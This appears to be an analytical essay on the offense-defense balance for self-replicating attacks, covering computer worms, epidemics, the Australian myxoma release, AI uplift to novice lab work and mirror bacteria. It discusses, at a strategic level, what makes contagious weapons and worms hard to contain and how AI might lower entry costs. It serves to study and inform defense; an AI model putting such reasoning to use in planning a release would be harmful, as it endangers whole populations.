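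Limiting a self-replicating attack to chosen targets can take extra work. An attacker who wants to hit only one country or one factory has to give every copy a way to recognize the right target and leave others alone. Healey calls Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment, "singularly high-end, targeted and sophisticated". Deliberate limits can also fail, as when NotPetya's developers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine but about a quarter of its infections were elsewhere. Although a more ambitious attack usually costs more, a self-replicating attack can cost more when it is meant to do less.

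A worm that spreads widely can still create risks for the attacker. A Ukrainian criminal group released the Conficker worm in 2008, and it spread to about 10 million machines. According to GovAI, it drew so much attention from security experts that it became "too hot to use", and the group never carried out a major attack with it. Fear of arrest or retaliation may therefore deter an attacker from releasing a worm that spreads widely, but it doesn't make the worm more expensive to build or stop it after release.

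A group that can't afford the entry cost of a worm does no harm, but one that can only just afford it may do as much harm as a superpower releasing the same worm.

### The victims supply the attack

Armies have long taken supplies and recruits from the places they conquer. Van Evera calls resources more cumulative when a conqueror can use small conquests to make larger ones. He argues that easy conquest makes resources more cumulative and losses harder to reverse. The rulers of ancient Sparta feared that an invading army would grow once it entered their territory, because slaves and dissident tribes would desert to it. Glaser and Kaufmann also include cumulativity among the factors that shape the offense-defense balance.

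The cost ratio can cope with a moderate amount of it. Suppose each conquered province supplies a fraction g of the forces needed to take the next one. An attacker that pays for an army big enough to take 10 provinces will end up with

10 / (1 − g)

provinces, as long as g is below 1. If g is one half, the army takes 20 provinces, so each costs the attacker half as much. The ratio shifts toward offense, but it still describes the attack, because an attacker who wants 40 provinces has to start with twice the army.

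This is the formula for an outbreak below the containment threshold, with g in place of R. A growing replicating attack is like a conquest with g above 1. Each captured target supplies more than enough to take the next, so the size of the starting force no longer limits the result. Conquerors can seldom keep g above 1 for long, because they have to leave garrisons behind and a captured factory may need months to produce anything for them. A captured computer, by contrast, can start attacking others within seconds and needs no guard.

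Defenders' own purchases can also give the attack more targets. A hospital that buys a spare server has protected itself against a broken disk, but if the spare runs the same software, a worm can infect it too. Healey cites a 2003 report in which security practitioners warned that a single design fault can make every redundant copy of a program fail under the same conditions. The usual ratio counts every dollar of defense as spent against the attacker, even though some of that money buys more machines for the worm to infect.

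### Defense pays off at the threshold

In a population of 10 million with 10 initial cases, an attack with an R of 1.1 hits about 1.8 million targets if it takes off, while one with an R of 0.9 hits about 100.

Suppose R0 is 3, and every $1 million of defense lowers R by 0.2. The attacker pays $1 million for an attack that starts with 10 targets, and can infect more targets by hand for $1,000 each. The attacker considers the attack a success if it hits at least 100,000 targets.

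| Defenders spend | R | Targets hit by the $1 million attack | Attacker's cost of hitting 100,000 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.0 | 8.0 million | $1 million | 0.20 |
| $7.5 million | 1.5 | 5.8 million | $1 million | 0.13 |
| $9.5 million | 1.1 | 1.8 million | $1 million | 0.11 |
| $10.5 million | 0.9 | 100 | about $11 million | 1.0 |
| $12.5 million | 0.5 | 20 | about $51 million | 4.1 |

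Raising defensive spending from $5 million to $9.5 million spares more than six million targets. Yet the cost ratio gets worse for defenders, falling from 0.20 to 0.11, because they spend more while the attacker still pays $1 million. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the extra spending did harm. The next $1 million takes R below 1 and raises the ratio about tenfold.

Once R is below 1, the attacker has a marginal cost again. At an R of 0.9, each target infected by hand leads to 10 infections in all, so an additional victim costs the attacker $100. At an R of 0.5, it costs $500. A replicating attack's marginal cost is therefore close to zero only while the attack is growing, and defenders can raise that cost by bringing R below 1.

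The number of targets reached changes steeply but continuously near the threshold. An attack with an R of 1.01 reaches about 200,000 targets if it takes off, and one with an R of 0.99 reaches about 1,000. An attack above the threshold may also die out by chance, as about four in ten do in the SIR model with 10 initial cases and an R of 1.1. Because the change is so steep, a small amount of spending near the threshold can matter more than a much larger amount far from it. In the example, the first $5 million spares only 1.4 million targets, and the last $2 million spares 80.

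Computer networks have a similar threshold. In simulations that Healey cites, cascading failures became far more likely once 43% of machines had the same exploitable flaw.

Armies face thresholds too, such as the superiority in forces that an attacker needs in Van Evera's example of a surprise attack. A cost ratio can therefore still be used when results change steeply, if we measure the cost of reaching the threshold.

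### Each defender's protection depends on the others

GovAI follows the scholar Rebecca Slayton in treating the offense-defense balance as a property of a particular attacker and defender, as Glaser and Kaufmann also do. The balance between Chinese spies and the US government, for example, differs from the balance between criminals and a hospital. This view suits a targeted break-in, where the outcome depends mostly on what the two sides do.

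Healey separates five ways of looking at the balance in cyberspace. The narrowest covers how well one system withstands a threat. Others compare one attacker with one defender, two adversaries operating on networks, or two states running campaigns against each other. The widest covers all attackers and defenders together, and Healey argues that only this systemwide view can account for an attack in which one action hits many victims. The choice of view changes what counts as evidence. One of the most complete collections of incidents between states has 267 cases from a decade, while a leading security database recorded nearly 30,000 confirmed incidents in a single year.

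A cost ratio for one attacker and one defender leaves out two effects of a replicating attack. First, the attack spreads through third parties. An infected supplier may pass a worm to a hospital that the attacker has never heard of, so the hospital's protection depends partly on the supplier's defenses. Second, the attack can spread back to the attacker's own country. NotPetya, which Russia launched, damaged companies in Russia. GovAI suggests that North Korea worries less about such blowback because few of its systems are exposed to the internet, though a worm could still hit an ally such as China.

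Economists call the defenders' problem interdependent security. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk also depends on what others do. For identical firms, they found two stable outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

A hypothetical case with two hospitals shows why the ratio fails. Each would lose $10 million from an infection, and can lose it only once. Without protection, a hospital has a 40% chance of catching the worm directly from outside. Protection costs $3.5 million and blocks that route, but not infection through the network the hospitals share. An unprotected hospital has a 20% chance of passing the worm to the other.

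If the other hospital has protection, buying it saves 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, which is worth the price. If the other hospital has none, there is a 20% chance that the worm gets in through the shared network anyway, and protection then saves nothing. Its value drops to

0.4 × 0.8 × $10 million = $3.2 million

and the hospital keeps its money. When neither buys protection, each expects to lose $5.2 million. They would both be better off paying $3.5 million. With ten unprotected neighbors instead of one, the chance that none of them passes on the worm is only 11%, and protection is worth about $430,000. Kunreuther and Heal likewise found that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

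In the two-hospital case, one hospital can end the standoff by protecting itself first, because this raises the value of the other hospital's protection from $3.2 million to $4 million. In a follow-up, Heal and Kunreuther worked out the conditions for this kind of tipping when the parties differ, and applied the framework to computer networks and vaccination. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds the idea of a critical coalition, a group whose decision to invest leads everyone else to invest.

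Protection that works against infection from every source creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a patch blocks the worm completely and costs each owner $20 of time. The population is again 10 million, R0 is 3, and everyone expects an attack. When 63% of owners have the patch, R is 1.1 and an unpatched machine has an 18% chance of infection. An infection does $1,000 of harm, so the patch is worth $176 to the machine's owner. At 70% coverage, R is 0.9, the chance of infection is about one in 30,000, and the patch is worth 3 cents. Owners who consider only their own risk stop installing the patch once its value falls below $20, at an R of about 1.01. The worm then infects about 67,000 machines and does $67 million of harm. About $7 million more patching would prevent nearly all of that harm, but no remaining owner would gain enough to justify the $20 cost.

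Owners can also spend money in ways that help only themselves. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models people who divide their spending between shared protection and private self-insurance. A backup is self-insurance because it reduces its owner's loss from an infection but doesn't stop the infected machine from attacking others. If a million firms buy backups, total spending on defense rises but R doesn't change. The paper argues that users often underestimate how closely their security strategies and their economic environment, including the type of threat they face, depend on each other, which makes their spending less effective.

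### Comparing entry cost with the cost of containment

A defender of the cost ratio has a good answer to most of this. The ratio never required harm to rise with the attacker's spending. It required a definition of success, and for a replicating attack the sensible definition is growth. One can then compare the entry cost, E, with the cheapest set of defenses that holds R at or below 1, whose cost is D:

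E / D

A larger number still favors defense. In the table above, E is $1 million and D is $10 million, so the ratio is 0.1.

This version solves several of the problems. It doesn't depend on when someone stops counting the harm, because neither cost includes harm. It also doesn't require the attacker's cost to rise with ambition, because the ratio is measured at the threshold where the outcome changes. And if D covers the whole population the attack could spread through, it includes the third parties that a comparison of two opponents leaves out.

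It also gives defenders credit for raising the entry cost. GovAI reports, using data from Calleja and colleagues, that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to 10 in 2018. It treats the two sides alike, too. An attacker can use one worm against millions of victims, but defenders can also use one improvement against every worm that relies on the same route. Healey argues that policy should favor such defenses and gives automatic Windows updates as an example.

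The attacker pays E once, while defenders may have to pay D every year, so any comparison must state the period it covers. The attacker can also pay more for a worm that spreads faster, which raises D. As Garfinkel and Dafoe found for invasions and cyberattacks, the balance can shift as investment grows, so one value of E / D won't hold at every level of spending.

The entry cost E may differ greatly from one attacker to the next. The attackers behind WannaCry used a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone else had leaked, so they didn't have to develop the hardest part themselves. The number of people who can afford the entry cost may then matter more than the cost itself. GovAI's survey suggests that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. It puts the chance that at least one of them would release a data-damaging worm within a year, if they were able to,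 at 99%. A ratio with a single attacker's cost in the numerator doesn't account for the number of potential attackers.

### What the repaired ratio leaves out

D is the cost of protection that already works when the attack begins, but many defenses take effect later. GovAI cites data from 2008 to 2014 in which it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. It thinks 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. An attack that doubles every three days grows 25-fold in two weeks. In three months it would double 30 times, growing about a billion-fold, if it didn't run out of computers first. Two responses can cost the same, and so give the same E / D, even if one takes effect three weeks later and, at this rate of growth, lets the attack do 128 times as much harm.

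Delay therefore needs its own measure. Healey proposes tracking how long defenders take to detect intruders. In 2016, nearly 70% of breaches took months or more to detect and about 25% took days or less. By 2020 the proportions had reversed. Healey suspects this was largely because victims of ransomware find out when attackers lock their files and demand payment.

Defenders also don't know R0 in advance. Suppose they believe it is 3 and spend $10.5 million to bring R down to 0.9. If R0 is really 3.3, the same money leaves R at 1.2, and the attack hits about 3.1 million targets if it takes off. If R0 is really 2.7, R falls to 0.6 and the attack hits 25. If these two values are equally likely, the average is more than 1.5 million targets, compared with the 100 the defenders would expect if R0 were 3. Another $2 million would bring R down to 0.8 even if R0 is 3.3, and limit the attack to 50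 targets. In the earlier table, that last $2 million spared only 80 targets and looked like a waste. When R0 is uncertain, it is probably the defenders' most valuable spending, but a cost ratio calculated from their best guess of R0 doesn't show this.

Someone also has to get the defenders to pay. D adds up the spending of every hospital, firm and household, but none of them decides the total. The two hospitals face the same prices whether both buy protection or neither does, so no ratio of prices can predict which will happen. Van Evera thought that easy conquest would at least bring threatened states together, because each would see that its neighbor's defeat could lead to its own. Some defenders may reason that way about a worm and pay to protect their suppliers. The two hospitals share this interest in each other's safety, but both may still do nothing.

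Coordination is sometimes easy because one company can act for millions of users. In 2004, Microsoft changed the default patch settings of Windows XP, and according to GovAI the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. If a patch works perfectly and the users who have it are a random sample, 5% coverage contains only worms with an R0 below about 1.05, while 90% coverage contains any worm with an R0 below 10. Where no company or government controls the default, that level of protection could be much harder to reach, even if every user's share of the cost is the same.

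### An unfavorable ratio and an undefined one

If an attack costs the attacker $1 million and the defenders $10 million, the cost ratio favors the attacker, but it is still a valid measure. Without any defense, an attack with an R0 of 3 would do about $9.4 billion of harm to the 10 million targets. Containment is therefore well worth $10 million, and a population richer than its attackers can keep paying for it.

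The ratio is undefined when one of the two costs doesn't exist. A vaccine that stops only 80% of infections can't contain an attack with an R0 above 5, so D has no value if that vaccine is the only defense. E has no value if nothing the attacker could build would spread under the existing protections. E also has no value if the attacker wants to hit 100,000 targets and no more, but R is above 1 and the copies can't be stopped, because no amount of spending would limit the attack to that number.

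The ratio in the clean-up table has a different defect, because its definition doesn't specify which day's value to use. The daily values fall from 1,000 to 0.001, and two people could reasonably choose different days.

Defenders who face an unfavorable cost ratio can pay the cost or look for a cheaper way to lower R. If D doesn't exist, buying more of the same vaccine won't contain the attack. Defenders then have to add a second defense that lowers R in another way, or accept the outbreak and spend the money on making each infection less harmful.

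## Pathogens

Epidemiologists have studied natural outbreaks closely enough to explain why health workers can stop some and not others. Nobody pays to start a natural outbreak, so the attacker has no costs to compare, only growth and delay. Deliberate releases of contagious agents are much rarer, and the best-measured one targeted rabbits.

### What makes an outbreak controllable

A new disease usually arrives before there is a vaccine for it, but health workers can still isolate people with symptoms and trace and quarantine their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) found that whether these measures are enough depends on R0 and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

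Suppose health workers isolate a fraction ε (epsilon) of patients the moment symptoms begin. The reproduction number becomes

R = R0 × (1 − ε + ε θ)

Patients who are not isolated go on infecting others as before, and those who are isolated have already caused a share θ of the infections they would otherwise have caused. If isolation is perfect, R equals R0 × θ, the number of people an average patient infects while showing no symptoms. The outbreak shrinks only if that number is below 1.

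Suppose three diseases each have an R0 of 3, and health workers isolate 90% of patients with symptoms. If 10% of a disease's transmission happens without symptoms, R falls to 0.57 and the outbreak dies out. At 40%, R is about 1.4 and the outbreak keeps growing. At 90%, isolation barely reduces transmission, and R is still 2.7.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses.

| Virus | R0 | Transmission without symptoms | Prediction |
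|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | above 1, at most about 5 | over 80% | Neither would have done much early on |

Smallpox may spread more easily than HIV, but it is much easier to control by these methods because smallpox patients mostly infect others after they are visibly ill. SARS is even easier to control because the amount of virus in a patient peaks 5 to 10 days after the illness begins, so health workers have some days to find the patient.

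The influenza prediction is less secure than the others. The upper bound of 21 comes from a 1978 outbreak at a boys' boarding school, where contact is unusually close. At an R0 of 2 and a θ of 40%, isolating 90% of patients immediately would bring R down to 0.92, just low enough for the outbreak to shrink. In practice, contact tracers would have almost no time to work, because people fall ill about two days after catching influenza and are infectious for three or four.

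All these predictions assume that isolation begins as soon as symptoms do. A delay has the same effect as a higher θ, since patients keep infecting others while they wait. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more before SARS patients entered hospital persisted throughout the outbreak, although they shortened over time.

Contact tracers can estimate θ, the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms, from the first few hundred cases by checking whether each person caught the disease from someone with symptoms. Fraser and colleagues wanted this to be a priority in any new outbreak. With the estimate, defenders can judge early on whether isolation has a chance of working, which they can't do from case counts alone.

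Testing can find infected people before they feel ill. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* defines a disease's controllability by the testing capacity needed to cut total infections to a given fraction, say half, of what they would otherwise be. A disease that needs more capacity is less controllable. This measure is closer to the defender's side of the cost ratio than R0 or θ, because governments have to buy testing capacity.

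### SARS and COVID-19

SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to other countries early the next year. By July 2003 health authorities had contained it with isolation, contact tracing and quarantine. *Epidemiological and genetic analysis of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Donnelly, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) describes how quickly the disease moved between countries and how quickly researchers gathered and analyzed the data. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, appeared in December 2019, and health authorities did not contain it worldwide.

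| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known case to first report to the World Health Organization | about three months | less than a month |
| Published genome to first authorized vaccine | no vaccine ever licensed | about 11 months |
| First authorized vaccine to a first dose for half the world | none | about another 11 months |
| Transmission without symptoms | under 11% | about 44% before symptoms |
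| Deaths | about 800 | about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 |
| Estimated economic loss | about $40 billion | more than $16 trillion |

The world responded faster to COVID-19 than to SARS at every step in the table but did far worse, probably because COVID-19 had a higher θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He et al., 2020) estimated this share at 44%. If R0 was about 2.5, the average patient infected 1.1 people before feeling ill, so the epidemic would have kept growing even if everyone with symptoms had been perfectly isolated. For SARS, with an R0 of 3 and a θ of 11%, the same calculation gives 0.33.

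Fraser and colleagues had concluded in 2004 that measures based on symptoms would fail against a disease like this, and that defenders would need others, such as restrictions on movement. New Zealand closed its border and locked down, and by June 2020 it had no known cases. China kept infections low for almost three years. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) reports that more than a billion people in China caught the virus in the six weeks after the country lifted its restrictions in December 2022. The restrictions had held R near or below 1 without making many people immune to infection, so almost the whole population was still susceptible when they ended. Many people had been vaccinated by then, which made the infections less deadly.

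Brent and colleagues compare the pandemic to a penetration test, in which a company hires experts to break into its own computers. They think humanity failed the test, and that the death toll stayed fairly low mainly because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected. That seems to understate the effect of the vaccines, which saved millions of lives. But humanity did fail to stop transmission. By the end of 2022, three out of four Americans had caught the virus at least once.

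The loss estimates are rough. The $16 trillion figure for COVID-19 comes from Jimmy Rosen, head of the antiviral drug organization READDI. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, 2026) quotes him in support of more funding for work like his. Even so, the figure may be too low, since in 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated $16 trillion for the United States alone by putting a dollar value on deaths and lasting illness as well as lost output. In the table, the COVID-19 loss is about 400 times the SARS loss.

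### The 100 Days Mission

Governments, companies and research bodies set up the 100 Days Mission in 2021 to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for worldwide use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that meeting the target for vaccines in 2020 would have saved about 8.3 million more lives.

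One hundred days is still a long time for a fast attack. It allows 33 doublings for an outbreak that doubles every three days, which would run out of people to infect before the vaccine was ready. The 100-day target helps if other measures slow the spread. If they stretch the doubling time to 12 days, 10 cases grow to about 3,200 in 100 days. In 326 days, about as long as the first COVID-19 vaccine took, they would grow to more than a billion.

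Developing a vaccine is only part of the delay. Giving half the world a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine took about as long as developing and authorizing one. If development had taken 100 days and delivery had gone no faster, the total would have dropped from about 22 months to 14. People in low-income countries waited longer, and fewer than one in ten of them had received a dose by the end of 2021.

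The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls the mission "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on countermeasures fell again in the 2024 financial year, and in 2025 the United States, Britain, Germany, France and other donors cut their funding further. The United States closed Project NextGen, a program for better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centers for discovering antiviral drugs. Treatments are furthest behind, with few candidates getting past early development.

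Countries adopted a global pandemic agreement in May 2025, although they were still negotiating its rules on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet the World Health Organization's standard for a stable, well-functioning system. But the procedures for activating these arrangements in an emergency remain largely untested, and the secretariat that tracks the mission is due to close in March 2027.

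Judged by the cost ratio, the funding cuts look like an improvement for defenders, who spend less while an attacker's costs stay the same.

### A virus released on purpose

European rabbits had been destroying Australian pasture since the nineteenth century. Farmers and governments fought them with poison, traps and fences, and each extra rabbit killed or mile fenced added to the cost. In 1950 government scientists tried myxoma virus. It causes mild disease in its natural hosts, rabbits native to the Americas, but it killed nearly every European rabbit it infected.

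The first releases, at a few sites in the Murray Valley, seemed to fail. The virus faded out at one site after another, and the scientists nearly gave up. In December, after wet weather had brought out huge numbers of mosquitoes, which carry the virus between rabbits, the disease began to spread rapidly. Within about three months it had reached across an area of southeastern Australia roughly a thousand miles wide. The scientists had done little new, but the mosquitoes had raised R above 1. After that the disease could spread without further spending, although state governments later paid for more releases to help it spread.

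The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues followed the disease for decades. In one population, it killed 99.8% of infected rabbits in the first season and about 90% in the next, so survivors rose from 2 in every 1,000 to about 100. By the usual estimates, Australia's rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years.

The virus then became less deadly. Fenner's group tested field samples on laboratory rabbits with no history of the disease, which let them measure changes in the virus separately from changes in the wild rabbits. Within a few years, most samples belonged to strains that killed between 70% and 95% of infected rabbits. Rabbits with the original strain usually died in less than two weeks, while those with weaker strains lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus from their skin. The mildest strains didn't take over, because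 rabbits recovered from them quickly and mosquitoes picked up less virus.

The rabbits also evolved resistance. Fenner's group caught young wild rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with a standard strain. The strain killed about 90% of them at the start, but only about 25% of rabbits born some seven years later, after repeated outbreaks had left the more resistant animals to breed. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, to an estimated 200 to 300 million by 1991.

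Replicating attacks do not always weaken with time. As resistance spread among the rabbits, field strains became more dangerous again to laboratory rabbits without that resistance. The earlier weakening also came after hundreds of millions of rabbits had died. For people, a disease that kills 90% of those it infects would be only slightly better than one that kills 99.8%.

The attackers in this case faced little risk, because the virus doesn't infect humans. An outbreak of encephalitis in the same region in 1951 made the public doubt this, so Fenner and two other leading scientists injected themselves with myxoma virus to show that it was harmless to people.

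The virus was hard to contain. In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, infected two rabbits to clear his walled estate west of Paris. The disease escaped within months. It reached Britain the next year, and by the end of 1954 about 90% of the wild rabbits in France were dead. French hunters and rabbit breeders had good reason to call this an attack, just as Australian farmers had good reason to call it pest control. Armand-Delille had infected only two rabbits, but he had no way to limit how many others the disease killed.

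### Whether biology favors offense

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), RAND researchers Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster list the general differences between attacking and defending with biology. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, speed, cost, the number of possible threats and tolerance for failure favor the attacker. Access to tools and knowledge favors the defender, since governments and companies can work openly with large budgets while attackers have to hide.

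The entry on speed depends on replication, as does the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI is often offense-dominant in biology. SARS shows the limit of this argument. Defenders were slow and had no vaccine, but they still contained the outbreak because the disease spread slowly enough for them to respond.

The summary puts the cost of making a pathogen at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the cost of vaccines, stockpiles and response systems, which need indefinite funding, at billions. That is a ratio of about 1 to 10,000 in the attacker's favor. But most of the defensive spending would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked, because it also protects against natural disease. COVID-19 alone cost thousands of times more than a few billion dollars. A fairer ratio would count only the extra money governments spend because of attackers, and nobody seems to know how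 much that is.

According to the third entry, an attacker needs only one of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders must prepare for all of them. This difference matters most for vaccines, which work against one pathogen or a few related ones. Defenders can use air cleaning and respirators without knowing which pathogen is spreading, and they can also use isolation and contact tracing if it causes recognizable symptoms. Most of the 1,500 also can't sustain an epidemic among people.

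Finally, attackers can keep trying after they fail, and a single success could be catastrophic if R is above 1 when it happens. If R is below 1, the outbreak stays small. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated a virus escaping from a laboratory and health authorities responding with tracing, quarantine and school closures. With an R0 below 1.5, the chance of an epidemic was under 10%, mostly because the escape might go unnoticed for too long. When it was noticed in time, containment almost always worked, usually after only three infections.

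Some of the worse outbreaks in that simulation required isolating about 500 people, and the plan assumed closing 90% of schools within 30 kilometers for three weeks. These measures are still far less disruptive than an epidemic, but a government has to be willing to impose them when it knows of only a few cases.

A count of four asymmetries against one is therefore weak evidence of how large the attacker's advantage is. The asymmetries also aren't independent, since speed is much of the reason that defense is so expensive and that one failure can be so serious. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that attack and defense in biology are asymmetric but that future technology might conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

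### The entry cost, and whether AI lowers it

The price of materials is a poor measure of how hard it is to carry out a biological attack, because laboratory work also takes skill that people mostly learn by practice. If AI systems can replace some of that practice, more people could carry out an attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could do so in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

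Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters off.

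Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

Other measures, however, tended to favor the participants with language models. They got further on average in every task and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers decided on that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and participants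 with access to the models thought less of them at the end than near the beginning.

The trial is probably a fair measure of how much language models could help a beginner in mid-2025. It is much less informative about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal and people have become better at using them. On the other hand, the participants started with a fully stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build in secret, and carrying out an attack requires much more than completing the tasks.

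AI developers have been reluctant to rely on such gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers a RAND report from August 2026, whose lead author said that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". The RAND report proposes nine measures, including controls on information and materials, and treats preparedness for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. This fits the containment threshold, because an attacker who expects health workers to hold R below 1 has much less to gain from a release.

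Even a modest rise in the success rate matters more for a replicating attack than for an ordinary one. Suppose 20 groups each try independently to build a weapon, and AI raises each group's chance of success from 5% to 7%. Expected harm rises by 40% whether the weapon is a bomb or a contagious agent. But with a contagious agent, the first success may cause most of the harm that all 20 could cause together, so the chance that at least one group succeeds matters most. That chance rises from 64% to 77%.

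### Why there have been so few attacks

If contagious weapons were as attractive as the cost figures suggest, someone would probably have used one by now. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen roughly a millionfold since the first was sequenced, but biological attacks haven't become noticeably more common or more harmful.

One reason is that a contagious weapon is useless for most purposes. A state that wants territory, or a group that wants concessions, must be able to direct the harm and stop it. When Japanese forces spread disease in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in 1942, their own troops moved into the contaminated area and reportedly suffered some 10,000 casualties. COVID-19 reached Antarctic research stations and isolated peoples in the Amazon, so no attacker could rely on borders to keep out a similar virus. The American weapons program, which President Nixon ended in 1969,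 concentrated on agents that hardly spread between people.

The main counterexample is the Soviet program, which produced smallpox as a weapon. A state can also vaccinate its own people first, though mass vaccination would be hard to hide. The argument does not apply to people who want to kill indiscriminately. One example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with considerable money and trained scientists that was preparing for the end of the world.

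Aum is also the best evidence for the other reason, that biological attacks are hard to carry out. It tried to use biological agents several times in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody with them. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars, but none died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

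None of these attacks depended on spread from person to person, so they are evidence about the entry cost but not about growth. Accidents provide a little evidence about growth. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, nearly all of them in a narrow strip downwind, but the outbreak spread no further. Two years earlier, an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If they are right, somebody started a global epidemic without meaning to or paying anything for it, and fear of blowback can't prevent unintended epidemics.

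Nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose with a contagious human disease in the past fifty years. That record rules out frequent attacks, but it is too short to show that the risk is small enough to ignore. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, fifty years without one would happen about 60% of the time. Even at 6% a year, it would happen about one time in twenty. With losses on the scale of COVID-19, a 1% annual chance amounts to an expected loss of $160 billion a year.

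### Mirror life

Ordinary pathogens face considerable resistance even without medical care. Immune systems destroy most of the microbes that enter a body, and other organisms eat or infect bacteria in soil and water. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria might escape much of this resistance. Nobody has made such bacteria, and they may never exist.

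Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune defenses recognize and break down invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists fear that many of those defenses would work poorly or not at all against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably fail to kill it for the same reason. The bacterium could then cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants, and persist in the environment.

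Most outbreaks slow down as hosts become immune. If the warning is right, every host in many species would be susceptible, and survivors might not gain lasting protection. People might catch the bacteria mainly from soil, water or dust, in which case isolating patients would do little good.

Much of this is uncertain. A mirror bacterium would have trouble feeding itself, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists answer that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, but nobody can test in advance how well a complete organism would grow outside a laboratory. Parts of the immune system might also respond better than the scientists expect. Some existing antibiotics could work, and chemists might make mirror versions of others. These drugs would help patients but couldn't protect forests or wild animals.

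The group thinks making a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away and would take a large effort. It recommends that nobody try, unless new evidence shows the organism would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped. It is harder to agree on how early such research should stop. Mirror-image proteins are harmless on their own and could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which steps between such molecules and a living cell researchers should avoid.

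A ban on creating mirror cells would sacrifice little now, because nobody can yet make one, however much they spend. Each step toward the first mirror cell would lower the cost of making one for everyone who tried later, and nobody has a plausible way to contain the organism once it is growing in the wild.

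## Computer worms

Hardly anyone has released a contagious human disease on purpose, but people have released computer worms many times. Worms are therefore the best evidence of what deliberate self-replicating attacks do. All the worms described here have fixed code, so every copy runs essentially the same program as the first. (Worms that use a language model to adapt to each machine are a recent development.)

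### How a worm spreads

A computer worm running on one machine finds another, gets in, copies itself there and starts the copy. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, classifies worms by how they find targets, what carries them, what activates each new copy, what the payload does and who the attackers are. The payload is the part of the program that does the attacker's damage. An email worm, for example, may find targets in the victim's address book, travel as an attachment and start when somebody opens it. The fastest worms need no help from users, because they exploit a flaw that lets a stranger run code on a machine by sending it a malformed message.

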